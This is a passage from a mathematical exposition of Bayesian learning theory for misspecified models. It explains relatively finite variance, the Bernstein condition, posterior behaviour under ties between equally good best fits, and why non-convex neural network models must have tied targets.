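where ⟨g, h⟩ is the average of g(x)h(x) over inputs. For c below 1, divide both sides by 1 − c. The result is precisely the statement that μ_w is no closer than μ_0 to the point

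μ_0 + (μ* − μ_0)/(1 − c).

This point lies on the line from μ_0 through μ*, 1/(1 − c) times as far from μ_0 as the truth μ* is. The condition therefore holds exactly when we can move the truth some distance farther from its best fit μ_0 along this line and μ_0 is still a nearest point. With c = 1/2 we can move the truth to twice its original distance from μ_0, and with c = 0.1 we can move it about 11% farther.

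If the model contains the true mean function, then μ* = μ_0 and the inequality holds with c = 1, whatever the shape of the model. This is true even if the model assumes the wrong noise variance or distribution. An example is the normal model with truth N(0, 4), where the mean functions are constant.

For an example with a misfit in the mean function, suppose that x is uniform on [0, 2π] and the model is a wave of fixed amplitude and unknown phase, μ_w(x) = √2·cos(x − w). The true mean function is r√2·cos x with 0 < r < 1, a weaker wave than any in the model. The functions μ_w form a circle of radius 1, and the truth lies inside it at distance r from the centre. The best phase is w = 0, and

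‖μ* − μ_w‖² − ‖μ* − μ_0‖² = 2r(1 − cos w), while ‖μ_w − μ_0‖² = 2(1 − cos w).

The best constant is therefore c = r. If the truth moves directly away from its best fit, it reaches the centre of the circle when its distance from that fit has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − r). Every phase fits equally well there. A truth with r = 0.9 reaches the centre at ten times its original distance, while a truth with r = 0.1 is already nine tenths of the way from its best fit to the centre. At r = 0 the truth is at the centre and the condition fails.

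### Convex sets of functions

A set of functions is *convex* if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Suppose the mean functions in the model form a convex set. Then μ_0 + t(μ_w − μ_0) is also in the model for every t between 0 and 1, so it cannot be closer to μ* than μ_0 is. Going from μ_0 to this function changes the squared distance to μ* by

−2t⟨μ_w − μ_0, μ* − μ_0⟩ + t²‖μ_w − μ_0‖².

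For small t, the term with t dominates the term with t², so the inner product cannot be positive. Setting t = 1 then gives

‖μ* − μ_w‖² − ‖μ* − μ_0‖² ≥ ‖μ_w − μ_0‖²,

which is the condition with c = 1. Van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, gives the same calculation and notes that for a linear space of functions the two sides are equal, as in Pythagoras's theorem. However far we move the truth away from a convex set along the line from its best fit, the best fit stays the same. In terms of the log density ratio, E[f] ≥ E[f²]/(2τ² + 8B²).

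Convexity concerns the functions, so it also covers singular models with unrealizable truths. Let μ_w(x) = abx, with a and b between −1 and 1 and x uniform on [−1, 1]. The functions are all the lines through the origin with slopes from −1 to 1, which form a convex set. Suppose the true mean function is x² and the noise is standard normal. The best slope is zero, so the optimal parameters form the cross ab = 0, and

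E[f] = a²b²/6, E[f²] = a²b²(10/21 + a²b²/20).

Their ratio stays between 0.31 and 0.35. Relatively finite variance holds although the truth is both singular and unrealizable, and Watanabe's formula applies with λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

Most neural networks do not give convex sets of functions. The average of two networks with H hidden units each is a network with 2H hidden units, and in general no network with H units computes the same function. Weaker properties than convexity also suffice. *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016) uses an assumption called *convex luckiness*, which requires that μ_0 remain the best fit when we add all weighted averages of the model's functions to the model. This again gives c = 1.

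*Chaining Bounds for Empirical Risk Minimization* (2016) requires only that μ_0 fit at least as well as the midpoint between μ_0 and each μ_w. For squared error, this is the geometric condition with c = 1/2. The wave model satisfies the midpoint requirement only when r is at least 1/2. It does not satisfy convex luckiness for any r below 1, because averages of waves with different phases can reproduce the weaker wave exactly. Relatively finite variance, however, holds for every positive r.

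### The Bernstein condition

Researchers in frequentist learning theory use the same inequality under another name. They study estimators such as *empirical risk minimization*, which selects the parameter with the lowest average loss on the sample. Van Erven and colleagues define the *Bernstein condition* as

E[(ℓ_w − ℓ_0)²] ≤ B · (E[ℓ_w − ℓ_0])^β for all w,

where ℓ_w is the loss of parameter w on a random observation, ℓ_0 is the loss of the best parameter, B is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. For log loss, ℓ_w − ℓ_0 is the log density ratio f. The case β = 1 is therefore relatively finite variance with c = 1/B. They attribute this form to Bartlett and Mendelson (2006), and *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (2021) traces the assumption back to earlier work by Massart.

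Van der Laan explains informally why the Bernstein condition leads to fast learning. The selected parameter fits the sample at least as well as w0 does, so its excess loss K cannot be larger than the sampling error, which is roughly √(Var(f)/n). If we know only that the variance is bounded, K is at most of order 1/√n. Under the Bernstein condition with β = 1, K is at most about √(BK/n), and solving for K gives B/n. At n = 10,000, this lowers the bound from order 0.01 to order 0.0001. Watanabe's proof needs the condition between these two scales. A rigorous proof must control the noise at all parameters at once, which makes the rate slower for very large models. For β below 1, the corresponding rate is n^(−1/(2−β)).

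The role of convexity was also familiar in this literature before Watanabe's papers of 2010. Lee, Bartlett and Williamson showed in 1998 that with squared loss a convex class allows the 1/n rate even when it does not contain the true function. Li proved a related result for log loss in 1999, in which the densities themselves form a convex set, as they do in a mixture with known components and unknown weights. The small-step argument then gives E[e^(−f)] ≤ 1, and hence

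K(w) ≥ E[f + e^(−f) − 1].

From here the proof for realizable truths with f ≤ M works without change.

Van Erven and colleagues generalize Li's inequality to E[e^(−ηf)] ≤ 1 for some η > 0, which they call the *central condition*. When the truth is N(0, 4) and the model is N(a, 1), the condition holds for η up to 1/4. For bounded losses, they prove that the central condition is equivalent to the Bernstein condition with β = 1. For unbounded losses, either can hold without the other. If the truth is realizable and a is unbounded, the model N(a, 1) satisfies the central condition but not the Bernstein condition. If a is bounded and the data have polynomial tails with a finite fourth moment, the Bernstein condition can hold while E[e^(−ηf)] is infinite for every η. Watanabe's condition agrees with the Bernstein condition in both cases.

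Without convexity, no single constant works for every truth. In the wave model, c = r, which is positive for each truth with r > 0 but can be arbitrarily small. *From Stochastic Mixability to Fast Rates* (2014) describes a similar effect for a related condition, where learning is hard near the problems that violate it. At least when there are finitely many possible inputs, every closed, non-convex set of functions has such problems, because a theorem of Bunt and Motzkin guarantees a target with two or more nearest points in the set. The paper on stability uses Koltchinskii's version of the Bernstein condition, which allows several best fits and still gives the 1/n rate. That version cannot replace relatively finite variance in the free energy formula, which requires essential uniqueness.

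## A fair coin and two equally wrong coins

The simplest way for relatively finite variance to fail is a tie. Suppose the true distribution is a fair coin and the model contains only two coins, one with probability 0.3 of heads and one with probability 0.7. By symmetry, both have the expected log loss

L0 = −½ log 0.3 − ½ log 0.7 ≈ 0.780,

compared with log 2 ≈ 0.693 for the fair coin. Both coins are optimal, but they are different distributions.

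If w0 is the 0.7 coin and w is the 0.3 coin, the log density ratio f is log(7/3) ≈ 0.847 on heads and −0.847 on tails, so E[f] = 0 and E[f²] ≈ 0.718. The condition would require 0 ≥ 0.718c, which no positive c satisfies.

Every tie violates the condition for the same reason, as Nagayasu and Watanabe also prove. For any two optimal parameters, f has mean zero, so the condition would require 0 ≥ c · E[f²], which holds only if the two parameters give the same distribution.

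### The free energy of the two coins

Suppose that n tosses give H heads and T tails. The log-likelihood ratio of the 0.7 coin to the 0.3 coin is S = (H − T) · log(7/3). If each coin has prior probability ½, then

Z_n = ½ · 0.7^H · 0.3^T + ½ · 0.3^H · 0.7^T = e^(−nL0) · cosh(S/2),

and therefore

F_n = nL0 − log cosh(S/2).

This formula is exact. S is a sum of n independent steps of ±0.847, so it has mean zero and standard deviation 0.847√n. When |S| is large, log cosh(S/2) is very nearly |S|/2 − log 2. The average of |S|/2 is 0.847√n/√(2π), or about 0.338√n, which gives

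E[F_n] = nL0 − 0.338√n + log 2 + terms that vanish as n grows.

Watanabe's formula has no √n term and its random remainder stays bounded, but here the random part grows with the sample size. At n = 10,000 it lowers the free energy by about 33 on average, with a standard deviation of about 26 across samples. There is no log n term because the prior gives each coin a fixed positive probability, so the prior mass of optimal parameters does not shrink as the tolerance ε goes to zero.

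### False confidence

The posterior odds of the 0.7 coin against the 0.3 coin are e^S. If 100 tosses give 55 heads, the odds are (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1, in favour of the 0.7 coin, and 45 heads would give the same odds in favour of the 0.3 coin. A fair coin produces an imbalance at least this large in 37% of 100-toss samples, even though neither model coin predicts its future tosses better than the other.

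More data make the problem worse. Both coins keep at least 1% of the posterior only if H and T differ by 5 or less. The chance of this shrinks like 1/√n, from 38% after 100 tosses to 4% after 10,000. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, call this the fair-coin paradox. For coins with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, they calculate that the posterior is between 1% and 99% in 27% of samples of 1,000 tosses but in only 0.9% of samples of a million.

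The favoured coin also changes as n grows, because H − T is a random walk that returns to zero infinitely often. Each coin keeps regaining the lead, though the intervals between changes get longer. An analyst who doubled a large sample to check the result would find the same coin ahead three times out of four. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, had already shown that the posterior concentrates on a set that may contain more than one point, and that it need not converge to any distribution over that set.

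Yang and Zhu found that this polarization depends on whether the tied models are distinct at their best fits. Suppose the data come from N(0, 1), and we compare the models N(θ, 1) with θ < 0 and N(θ, 1) with θ > 0. Both fit best as θ approaches 0, where they become the same distribution. In large samples, the posterior probability of θ > 0 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so it is seldom close to either. For data from N(0, 4), extreme values are more common, but the probability still has a continuous distribution. Relatively finite variance holds in both cases, and the log-likelihood ratio between the two halves of the model stays bounded in probability, whereas with the two coins it grows like √n.

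Yang and Zhu studied the paradox because of a problem in evolutionary biology. Bayesian programs that reconstruct family trees of species from DNA often give a tree a posterior probability near 100%, but give similar support to a conflicting tree when the biologist changes the evolutionary model or the selection of species. In one of their simulations, four species separated at the same time, but the analysis included only the three trees in which they separate in pairs. It also used a model in which every DNA site evolves at the same rate, which was false for the simulated data. The three trees were equally wrong and distinct, and with long sequences the posterior usually concentrated on one of them at random.

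### The √n theorem

Nagayasu and Watanabe generalize the coin calculation to models with continuous parameters and finitely many different optimal distributions. They assume that W splits into regions W_1, …, W_k, one for each optimal distribution, and that relatively finite variance holds within each region. Then

E[F_n] = nL(w0) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

and if E[G_n] has an asymptotic expansion,

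E[G_n] = L(w0) − μ/(2√n) + terms smaller than 1/√n.

*Generalization Analysis on dependency of Model Complexity in Bayesian Deep Neural Network* (Nagayasu, 2024) states the assumption more simply. It requires that for every w, at least one optimal parameter satisfies the inequality, with the same c for all w. When the distribution at w is close to one optimal distribution, only that optimal distribution can satisfy the inequality, because the log density ratio relative to any other has a mean close to zero but a second moment that is not.

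The proof applies Watanabe's theorem to each region separately. Let w0i be an optimal parameter in region i, and let λ_i and m_i be the learning coefficient and multiplicity there. The marginal likelihood is a sum,

Z_n = ∑ exp(−nL_n(w0i)) · Z_i,

where Z_i is the integral of exp(−n(L_n(w) − L_n(w0i))) φ(w) over region i. By the earlier argument, Z_i is n^(−λ_i)(log n)^(m_i−1) times a random factor of order one.

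All the w0i have the same expected loss, but their losses on the sample differ. By the central limit theorem,

nL_n(w0i) = nL(w0) − √n · g_i,

where g_1, …, g_k are approximately jointly normal for large n, with mean zero and the same covariances as the log-likelihoods log p(X|w0i) of a single observation. The exponents in the sum therefore differ by amounts of order √n, and the region with the largest g_i usually dominates. A sum of k positive terms lies between its largest term and k times that term, so replacing the sum with its maximum changes F_n by at most log k. Hence

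F_n = nL(w0) − √n · max g_i + λ_i log n − (m_i − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

where λ_i and m_i now belong to the winning region. Averaging gives the theorem, with μ equal to the expected maximum of the limiting normal variables. The maximum has a positive mean although each g_i has mean zero. For two optimal distributions,

μ = σ/√(2π),

where σ is the standard deviation of log p(X|w01) − log p(X|w02). For the two coins σ = 0.847, which gives 0.338 again.

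The proof does not cover a continuum of optimal distributions, as in the earlier wave model when the truth lies at the centre of the circle. In that case, every neighbourhood of one best phase contains other best phases, so no division into regions satisfies the assumption.

### Why the loss falls below that of either coin

The generalization formula has a minus sign in front of μ. On average, the Bayesian predictive distribution has a lower loss than any single parameter in the model, and its expected loss rises towards L(w0) as n grows.

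Nagayasu and Watanabe's explanation is that the posterior concentrates on whichever optimum is closest to the sample. This accounts for the lower free energy, which measures fit to the observed data, but not for the lower loss on new data, where all the optimal distributions have the same expected loss. That lower loss comes from samples for which the posterior concentrates on neither of the two coins.

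If the coins have equal posterior weight, as they do before the first toss, the predictive distribution gives heads probability ½ · 0.3 + ½ · 0.7 = ½. This is the true distribution, and its loss is 0.693. Because the logarithm is concave, any mixture of two different distributions with loss L0 has a loss below L0, even if the weights are unequal. As the posterior concentrates on one coin, the loss approaches 0.780.

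The improvement is noticeable only when |S| is at most a few units, and the probability of this is of order 1/√n because S has standard deviation σ√n. We can calculate the average directly for a model with two tied distributions. The density of S near zero is about 1/(σ√(2πn)), and the integral of the improvement over all values of S is σ²/2. Their product is

σ/(2√(2πn)) = μ/(2√n),

in agreement with the theorem. For the coins this is about 0.169/√n, or 0.017 at n = 100.

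The direct calculation does not assume that E[G_n] has an expansion. The coins do not quite satisfy that assumption. Because S moves in steps of fixed size, the coefficient of 1/√n is 0.16904 for even n and 0.16898 for odd n.

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) use the word *hypercompression* for a posterior whose average predicts much better than the distributions it averages. They found a more harmful version in linear regression when the noise level varies between observations but the model assumes it is constant. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to worse and worse models of higher dimension.

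Nagayasu compares the rising loss with deep double descent, in which a neural network's test error can increase with more training data, but leaves open whether the two are connected. The mechanism in the coin example cannot apply directly to a single trained network, because the loss of any one parameter is at least L(w0). Only an average over parameters can approach L(w0) from below.

Nagayasu and Watanabe also leave open whether WAIC and WBIC still work under ties. For the two coins, both work on average. At β = 1/log n, WBIC is nL0 − (S/2) · tanh(S/(2 log n)), and its mean differs from the mean of F_n by a bounded amount. The training loss T_n averages L0 − 3μ/(2√n), and the correction V_n/n averages μ/√n. WAIC therefore has mean L0 − μ/(2√n) to leading order, the same as the generalization loss.

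On individual samples, however, WAIC can be far from the true loss. If 100 tosses give 50 heads, the predictive distribution matches the true distribution and the true loss is 0.693, but WAIC is 0.873. With 55 heads, the true loss is 0.780 and WAIC is 0.738.

### Noise against the learning coefficient

When all optimal parameters give the same distribution, they fit every sample equally well. The posterior then favours the parts of the optimal set with the smallest λ, because more of the prior lies near them. This effect weakens when the optimal distributions differ.

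Suppose that region 1 has a smaller learning coefficient than region 2, and that both have multiplicity 1. The difference between their free energies is

F^(2) − F^(1) = (λ_2 − λ_1) log n + √n · (g_1 − g_2) + a bounded term.

The advantage of region 1 grows like log n, while the noise has standard deviation σ√n. *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) makes the same comparison for two regular models, where half the difference in the number of parameters replaces λ_2 − λ_1.

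For example, let σ = 0.847, as for the coins, and let λ_2 − λ_1 = 2. At n = 10,000, the lower learning coefficient gives region 1 a free energy advantage of 18, but the noise is about 85, so region 1 has the lower free energy in about 59% of samples. At n = 1,000,000, the advantage is 28 and the noise is about 850, so the share falls to 51%. It approaches 50% as n grows.

This explains why λ̂ in the theorem is an average of the λ_i, each weighted by the probability that its region fits the sample best. If λ_1 = 1 and λ_2 = 3, the average free energy contains the term 2 log n. The learning coefficient calculated from the volume of nearly optimal parameters would be 1, because the smaller exponent dominates the volume. With three or more optimal distributions, the probabilities depend on the correlations between their log-likelihoods. For example, two nearly identical distributions tend to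 split the probability that either would have without the other.

Reaching the limiting behavior can take many samples. With λ_2 − λ_1 = 50, region 1's advantage at n = 10,000 is about 460, more than five times the noise. The noise does not match the advantage until about n = 600,000. When differences in λ are large, the learning coefficient can therefore determine the choice between tied solutions at practical sample sizes, even though chance determines it in the limit.

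### Near ties

An exact tie requires either a symmetry or a coincidence. If the true probability of heads is r > ½, the 0.7 coin is the only optimum. The relatively finite variance condition then holds with c = (2r − 1)/0.847, and Watanabe's theory applies. But c goes to zero as r approaches ½, and when c is small, the theory is accurate only for very large samples.

Let δ be the gap in expected loss between two distributions, and let σ again be the standard deviation of their log ratio on one observation. After n observations, the log-likelihood ratio has mean nδ in favour of the better distribution and standard deviation σ√n. The two are equal at

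n = (σ/δ)².

With far fewer observations, the gap is invisible and the posterior behaves as if there were a tie.

Suppose the truth is again a fair coin, but the model contains coins with probabilities 0.3 and 0.69. The 0.69 coin is better by an average log-likelihood of δ ≈ 0.0092 per toss, with standard deviation σ ≈ 0.824. Its expected lead after n tosses, nδ, therefore equals the standard deviation of that lead, σ√n, at about 8,000 tosses. In 24% of samples of 100 tosses, the posterior favours the worse coin by more than 100 to 1. The worse coin leads in about 16% of samples after 8,000 tosses and in about 2% after 32,000. The relatively finite variance condition holds with c ≈ 0.014, regardless of the number of tosses.

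Huggins and Miller prove a limit theorem for this situation, letting the gap shrink as the sample grows so that δ√n/σ tends to a constant η. The posterior probability of the better distribution then converges to a random variable that is 1 with probability Φ(η) and 0 otherwise, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An exact tie is the case η = 0. At η = 2, the posterior puts almost all its probability on the worse distribution in about one sample out of 50.

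How long the false confidence lasts depends on σ as well as the gap δ. Yang and Zhu compare coins with probabilities 0.42 and 0.6 when the truth is ½. The 0.42 coin is slightly better, but after 1,000 tosses the posterior probability of the 0.6 coin exceeds 99% in 14.8% of samples. The probability of such an error stays above 1% for all sample sizes from 36 to 11,611. The problem disappears when they compare 0.42 with 0.4 instead, even though the gap is still about 0.0074. The difference is in σ, which is 0.364 for the coins on opposite sides of ½ and only 0.041 for those on the same side, so (σ/δ)² is about 2,400 for the first pair and 31 for the second.

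Near ties may be more relevant to real data than exact ones. In a simulation of four species, Yang and Zhu gave the correct tree a very short internal branch and again analysed the sequences with an overly simple evolutionary model. With 10,000 DNA sites and a 1% error threshold, they accepted a wrong tree in 16.6% of datasets.

Huggins and Miller recommend averaging the posterior over *bootstrap* datasets, which are random samples drawn with replacement from the original data. In the coin example with 55 heads in 100 tosses, many bootstrap datasets of 100 tosses contain fewer than 50 heads, so the averaged posterior probability of the 0.7 coin is about 84% instead of 99.98%. When the two models are exactly tied and the bootstrap datasets are as large as the original, the distribution of the averaged probability becomes uniform as the number of tosses n grows. The averaged probability converges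 to ½ if the bootstrap datasets are much smaller than the original but much larger than √n. The method requires extra computation, typically for about 100 posteriors, and gives slightly less decisive answers when one of the models is correct.

### The cost for estimators that choose one parameter

Ties also produce a 1/√n term in frequentist learning theory, but there the term is extra expected loss. Empirical risk minimization selects the coin with the lower loss on the sample. At an exact tie, both coins have the same expected loss, so either choice is equally good. The extra loss appears when the truth is slightly off the tie, because the sample can then favor the worse coin.

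For n tosses, let the true probability of heads be ½ + 0.375/√n, which is 0.5375 at n = 100. At that n, the 0.7 coin is now better by 0.064, but the 0.3 coin fits the sample better about 23% of the time. Averaged over all samples, the loss from choosing the wrong coin is 0.014. If the true probability keeps following this formula as n grows, the chance of error stays at about 23% and the average loss falls only like 1/√n. For any fixed true probability other than ½, the average loss eventually falls much faster.

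Mendelson proved a general version in 2008, and Lecué and Mendelson describe and strengthen it in *Sharper lower bounds on the performance of the empirical risk minimization algorithm* (2010). If a target has several different best fits in the model, then for every large enough n there is a nearby target with a single best fit on which empirical risk minimization has an excess loss of at least c/√n with probability at least 1/12, where c is a positive constant that depends on the model. For squared error, Lecué and Mendelson show how c increases with the expected maximum of a Gaussian process over the tied best fits. This expected maximum is the same kind of quantity as μ, with squared error in place of log loss.

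Upper bounds also get worse. *From Stochastic Mixability to Fast Rates* notes that the constants in the best known 1/n bounds go to infinity as the target approaches a tie, because the constant in the Bernstein condition does. At an exact tie, the general bound in *Local Rademacher complexities and oracle inequalities in risk minimization* (2007) is never smaller than order 1/√n, although the best achievable rate is often faster.

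A Bayesian mixture also pays a cost near a tie, but it recovers part of it in the samples where the posterior is split. For two distributions with gap δ = ησ/√n, the expected loss of the predictive distribution exceeds that of the better one by approximately

(σ/√n) · (η · Φ(−η) − ½φ(η)),

where φ is here the standard normal density. The first term is the cost of favouring the wrong distribution, and empirical risk minimization pays it in full. The second is the benefit of mixing. At η = 0 only the benefit remains, and the formula gives −μ/(2√n), as before. The total becomes positive at η ≈ 0.6 and reaches a maximum of about 0.04σ/√n near η = 1.2. The maximum for empirical risk minimization is about 0.17σ/√n, four times as large.

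## A sigmoid neuron and a Gaussian mixture fitted to symmetric targets

Nagayasu's thesis reports two simulations of ties in models with continuous parameters. In each, the target has a symmetry that the best fit lacks, so a reflected or rotated copy of the best fit is just as good.

### One neuron and a trapezoid

The true mean function in the first simulation is a trapezoid. It rises in a straight line from 0 at x = −2 to 1 at x = −1, stays at 1 until x = 1, and falls back to 0 at x = 2. The inputs are uniform on [−2, 2], and the outputs have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2. The model is a single sigmoid neuron, σ(ax + b) with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and has the same noise level.

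A sigmoid neuron can rise or fall but not both, so it can follow only one side of the trapezoid. The two optimal parameters (a, b) are (5.13, 7.71) and (−5.13, 7.71). The first gives a curve that climbs around x = −1.5 and then stays close to 1, so its error at the right-hand end is almost 1. The second gives the mirror image of this curve. Each optimum is regular on its own, so λ = 1 and m = 1 at both.

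Let s be the standard deviation, for one observation, of the log-likelihood ratio between the two best fits. Numerical integration gives s ≈ 4.44, so μ = s/√(2π) ≈ 1.77, and the √n theorem predicts

E[F_n] = nL(w0) − 1.77√n + log n + a bounded term.

The low noise makes this effect large. With a noise standard deviation of 1, the two curves would be harder to tell apart and μ would be only about 0.17.

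Nagayasu computed the free energy by summing over a grid of parameter values, for sample sizes n from 100 to 600 in steps of 100. The number of simulated datasets increased from 10,000 at n = 100 to 60,000 at n = 600, to keep the variance of the averages about the same. The difference between the simulated average and the formula without its bounded term stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence for the √n term, which changes from −17.7 to −43.4 over this range, but weaker evidence for the log n term, which changes by only 1.8.

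The prior is incorrectly described as uniform between 0 and 20 for a and between −20 and 20 for b, which excludes the optimum at a = −5.13. With only one optimum left, the √n term would disappear, and the difference from the formula would grow by about 26 between n = 100 and n = 600 instead of staying constant. The actual computation therefore almost certainly included negative values of a. The thesis, which appeared after the 2022 journal version, does not correct the description.

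The free energies also provide indirect evidence about the average generalization loss, which equals the average increase in free energy per additional sample. According to the formula, this loss is on average about 0.066 below L(w0) between n = 100 and n = 200, but only 0.036 below it between n = 500 and n = 600. A constant difference between the free energies and the formula therefore supports the prediction that the loss rises with more data.

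### Two Gaussians and four clusters

The second simulation measures the generalization loss directly. The true distribution is an equal mixture of four Gaussian clusters in the plane, centred at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), each with variance 1 in every direction. The model has only two such clusters, with adjustable centres and weights. Rotating the plane by 90 degrees leaves the true distribution unchanged but turns a best fit into a different distribution that fits equally well.

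A two-cluster model is a mixture of two normals along the line through its centres and a single normal across that line. The truth has variance 2 in every direction, so the single normal fits equally well whichever way the line points. Along a coordinate axis, the truth is an equal mixture of N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1), which the model can match exactly. The entropy power inequality, a theorem about sums of independent variables, implies that the truth has higher entropy in every other direction. The best fits therefore have equal weights and centres at either (±1, 0) or (0, ±1).

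Nagayasu drew parameters from the posterior with a Markov chain sampler, estimated the loss of the predictive distribution on 10,000 test points, and averaged the results of 100 runs at each sample size:

| Sample size | Mean generalization loss | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.569 | 0.011 |
| 200 | 2.584 | 0.010 |
| 300 | 2.581 | 0.010 |
| 400 | 2.585 | 0.011 |
| 500 | 2.586 | 0.011 |

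The thesis treats this increase as support for the theorem, but the loss rises by only 0.018 between n = 100 and n = 500. If the two means are independent, the standard error of their difference is 0.016, and chance alone would produce a rise at least this large about one time in eight. The thesis does not specify whether all runs used the same test points. If they did, the errors in the two means might partly cancel.

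The theorem does not clearly predict a rise at these sample sizes either. For this model μ ≈ 0.36, so the term −μ/(2√n) increases by 0.010 between n = 100 and n = 500. But the model has five parameters and each optimum is regular, so λ̂ = 5/2. If the term λ̂ log n in the free energy adds λ̂/n to the generalization loss, as it does in Watanabe's formula, this contribution decreases by 0.020 over the same range, and the predicted loss falls until about n = 750.

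Even this prediction is unreliable for such small samples, because the two optima are not well separated. Rotating the centres of one best fit by 45 degrees, halfway to the other, increases the expected loss by only about 0.012. With 100 observations, this is a log-likelihood difference of about 1.2, so the posterior spreads over every orientation instead of concentrating near the two best ones.

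The reported losses also disagree with the stated model. The thesis gives each cluster the normalizing factor 1/√(2π), but a density in two dimensions needs 1/(2π). With the stated factor, the true distribution has a loss of about 2.593, which no predictive distribution can beat on average, and each best fit has a loss of about 2.756, which is the value the loss should approach. All five reported means are below both numbers. Sampling error could explain the small gap below 2.593, but not the gap of at least 0.17 below 2.756. Using the correct factor would raise both numbers by 0.92 and widen the gaps.

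The neuron would be a better choice for a direct test. Its predicted loss is L(w0) − 0.885/√n + 1/n, which rises by about 0.044 between n = 100 and n = 600. The test would need thousands of runs, because the reduction in loss comes from the few samples for which the posterior is split between the two curves.

### The comparison with double descent

Nagayasu tentatively compares ties with deep double descent because the test error in the double-descent experiments does not approach zero, so the truth may lie outside the model there as well. This is weak evidence, since noisy labels would keep the error above zero even if the model contained the truth.

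The two effects should look different over a wide range of sample sizes. In double descent, the error peaks when the network can barely fit its training data, then falls as more data arrive. With a tie, the loss rises towards L(w0) from below and levels off. An experimenter could also replace the posterior average with a single parameter drawn from the posterior. This would remove the rise caused by a tie, which depends on averaging, so any remaining rise would have to have another cause.

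Nagayasu also suggests that a loss that rises with more data could be used to warn an analyst that the model is too small or does not fit a symmetry of the true distribution. A single neuron fitted to the trapezoid has both problems. The sum of the two best neurons, minus 1, is within 0.08 of the trapezoid everywhere. This function is symmetric, so a network with two hidden units and an output bias can fit both sides of the target equally closely.

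### Every fixed-size network has ties

Both simulations have ties by design. To see how common ties are in general, we can describe regression geometrically. The best fit is the function in the model nearest to the true mean function, and a tie occurs when two or more functions in the model are nearest to it.

If the functions in the model form a compact set that is not convex, at least one such target exists. The earlier theorem of Bunt and Motzkin covers the case of finitely many possible inputs. With infinitely many, the functions belong to a Hilbert space, which has distances and inner products but may have infinitely many dimensions. *Applications of Convex Analysis within Mathematics* (2013) contains a proof that a weakly closed set in a Hilbert space is convex exactly when every point of the space has a single nearest point in the set. This applies here because every compact set is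 weakly closed. *A Note on the Chebyshev Set Problem in Normed Linear Spaces* (2023) traces a closely related result to Efimov and Stechkin in 1961.

A picture shows why this is true when there are finitely many inputs. Above each function h in the model, we plot a point at height ½‖h‖². We then raise a plane with slope g from below until it touches the plot, which happens where ½‖h‖² − ⟨g, h⟩ is smallest. This expression differs from ½‖h − g‖² only by a constant, so the plane touches the plot above the functions nearest to g. If the set of functions is not convex, some plane spans a gap in it and touches the plot at two or more points, so the plane's slope is a tied target. For example, if the model contains only the numbers −1 and 1, both points have height ½ and a horizontal line touches them both. Its slope, 0, is equally far from −1 and 1.

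Neural networks meet the conditions of this theorem. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) prove in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* that the functions computed by networks of a fixed architecture do not form a convex set, except possibly when the activation function is a polynomial. Their result allows weights of any size, while Watanabe's theory requires a compact parameter set. The set of functions is still non-convex when the weights are bounded, provided the bound is large enough, because if it were convex for arbitrarily large bounds, it would also be convex without a bound. The bounded set is also compact, so some target has more than one best fit, and relatively finite variance fails for that target.

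*On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (2022) gives a similar result for networks of any depth with continuous, non-polynomial activations and unbounded weights. The functions that such networks can approximate arbitrarily well either form a non-convex set or include every function in the space. A compact set of functions cannot include every function in the space.

Christof (2020), in *On the Stability Properties and the Optimization Landscape of Training Problems*, finds particular ties in the case of finitely many inputs. The target is then a vector of labels, one for each input. The argument needs three assumptions:

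- Multiplying a network's outputs by a positive number gives the outputs of another network, as is the case when the output layer is linear.
- For every nonzero label vector, some network fits better than the constant 0.
- Some label vectors are impossible to fit exactly, even in the limit.

Let y be the label vector of length 1 that the networks fit worst, and let Θ be its squared distance from the nearest network outputs. Because we can rescale the outputs, all the nearest outputs lie at the same distance, √(Θ(1 − Θ)), from the point (1 − Θ)y. If they all lay to one side of this point, we could tilt y away from them and get a label vector that was even harder to fit, contradicting the choice of y. The nearest outputs must therefore surround the point, which takes at least two of them, and some pair is more than √(2Θ(1 − Θ)) apart. When Θ = ½, y has two equally good fits more than 0.7 apart.

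These fits differ on the training inputs, so the tie is not between networks with different weights that compute the same function. Christof concludes that uncountably many label vectors have ties, but the proof obtains them by multiplying y by every positive number, so they may all lie on a single ray in a high-dimensional space.

Near such a label vector, a tiny change in the labels can replace the best fit with a very different one. Christof notes that Kainen and colleagues had proved similar instability results for networks with one hidden layer in 1999 and 2001. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes the same problem as a failure of *continuous selection*, meaning that one typically cannot choose a best network for each target so that the network's function changes continuously with the target.

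### Most targets have no tie

Every large enough non-convex model has ties, but almost no targets are tied. If the model contains finitely many functions, a tied target must be equally far from two of them, so all tied targets lie on finitely many hyperplanes. *Neural networks in non-metric spaces* (2024) includes the corresponding result for infinite-dimensional spaces, where the tied targets form a *meagre* (topologically negligible) set.

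For infinite models, suppose again that there are finitely many possible inputs, and define

J(g) = max (⟨g, h⟩ − ½‖h‖²),

where the maximum is over all functions h in the model. The functions that achieve it are the ones nearest to g. J is a maximum of linear functions of g plus constants, so it is convex, and it has a kink wherever two different functions h achieve the maximum. A convex function of finitely many variables has kinks only on a set of volume zero. If we choose a target at random from any probability density, the probability of a tie is therefore zero.

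Ties are also easy to break. In any Hilbert space, moving a tied target slightly towards one of its nearest functions makes that function the only nearest one, a fact that Christof's proof uses. There are therefore targets without ties arbitrarily close to every tied target.

### Why symmetry produces ties

The argument from volume does not cover symmetric targets, because it assumes that nothing makes the target special. If the truth is unchanged when we replace x with −x, and the model contains the mirror image of each of its functions, then the mirror image of a best fit is also a best fit. A tie can be avoided only if every best fit is symmetric.

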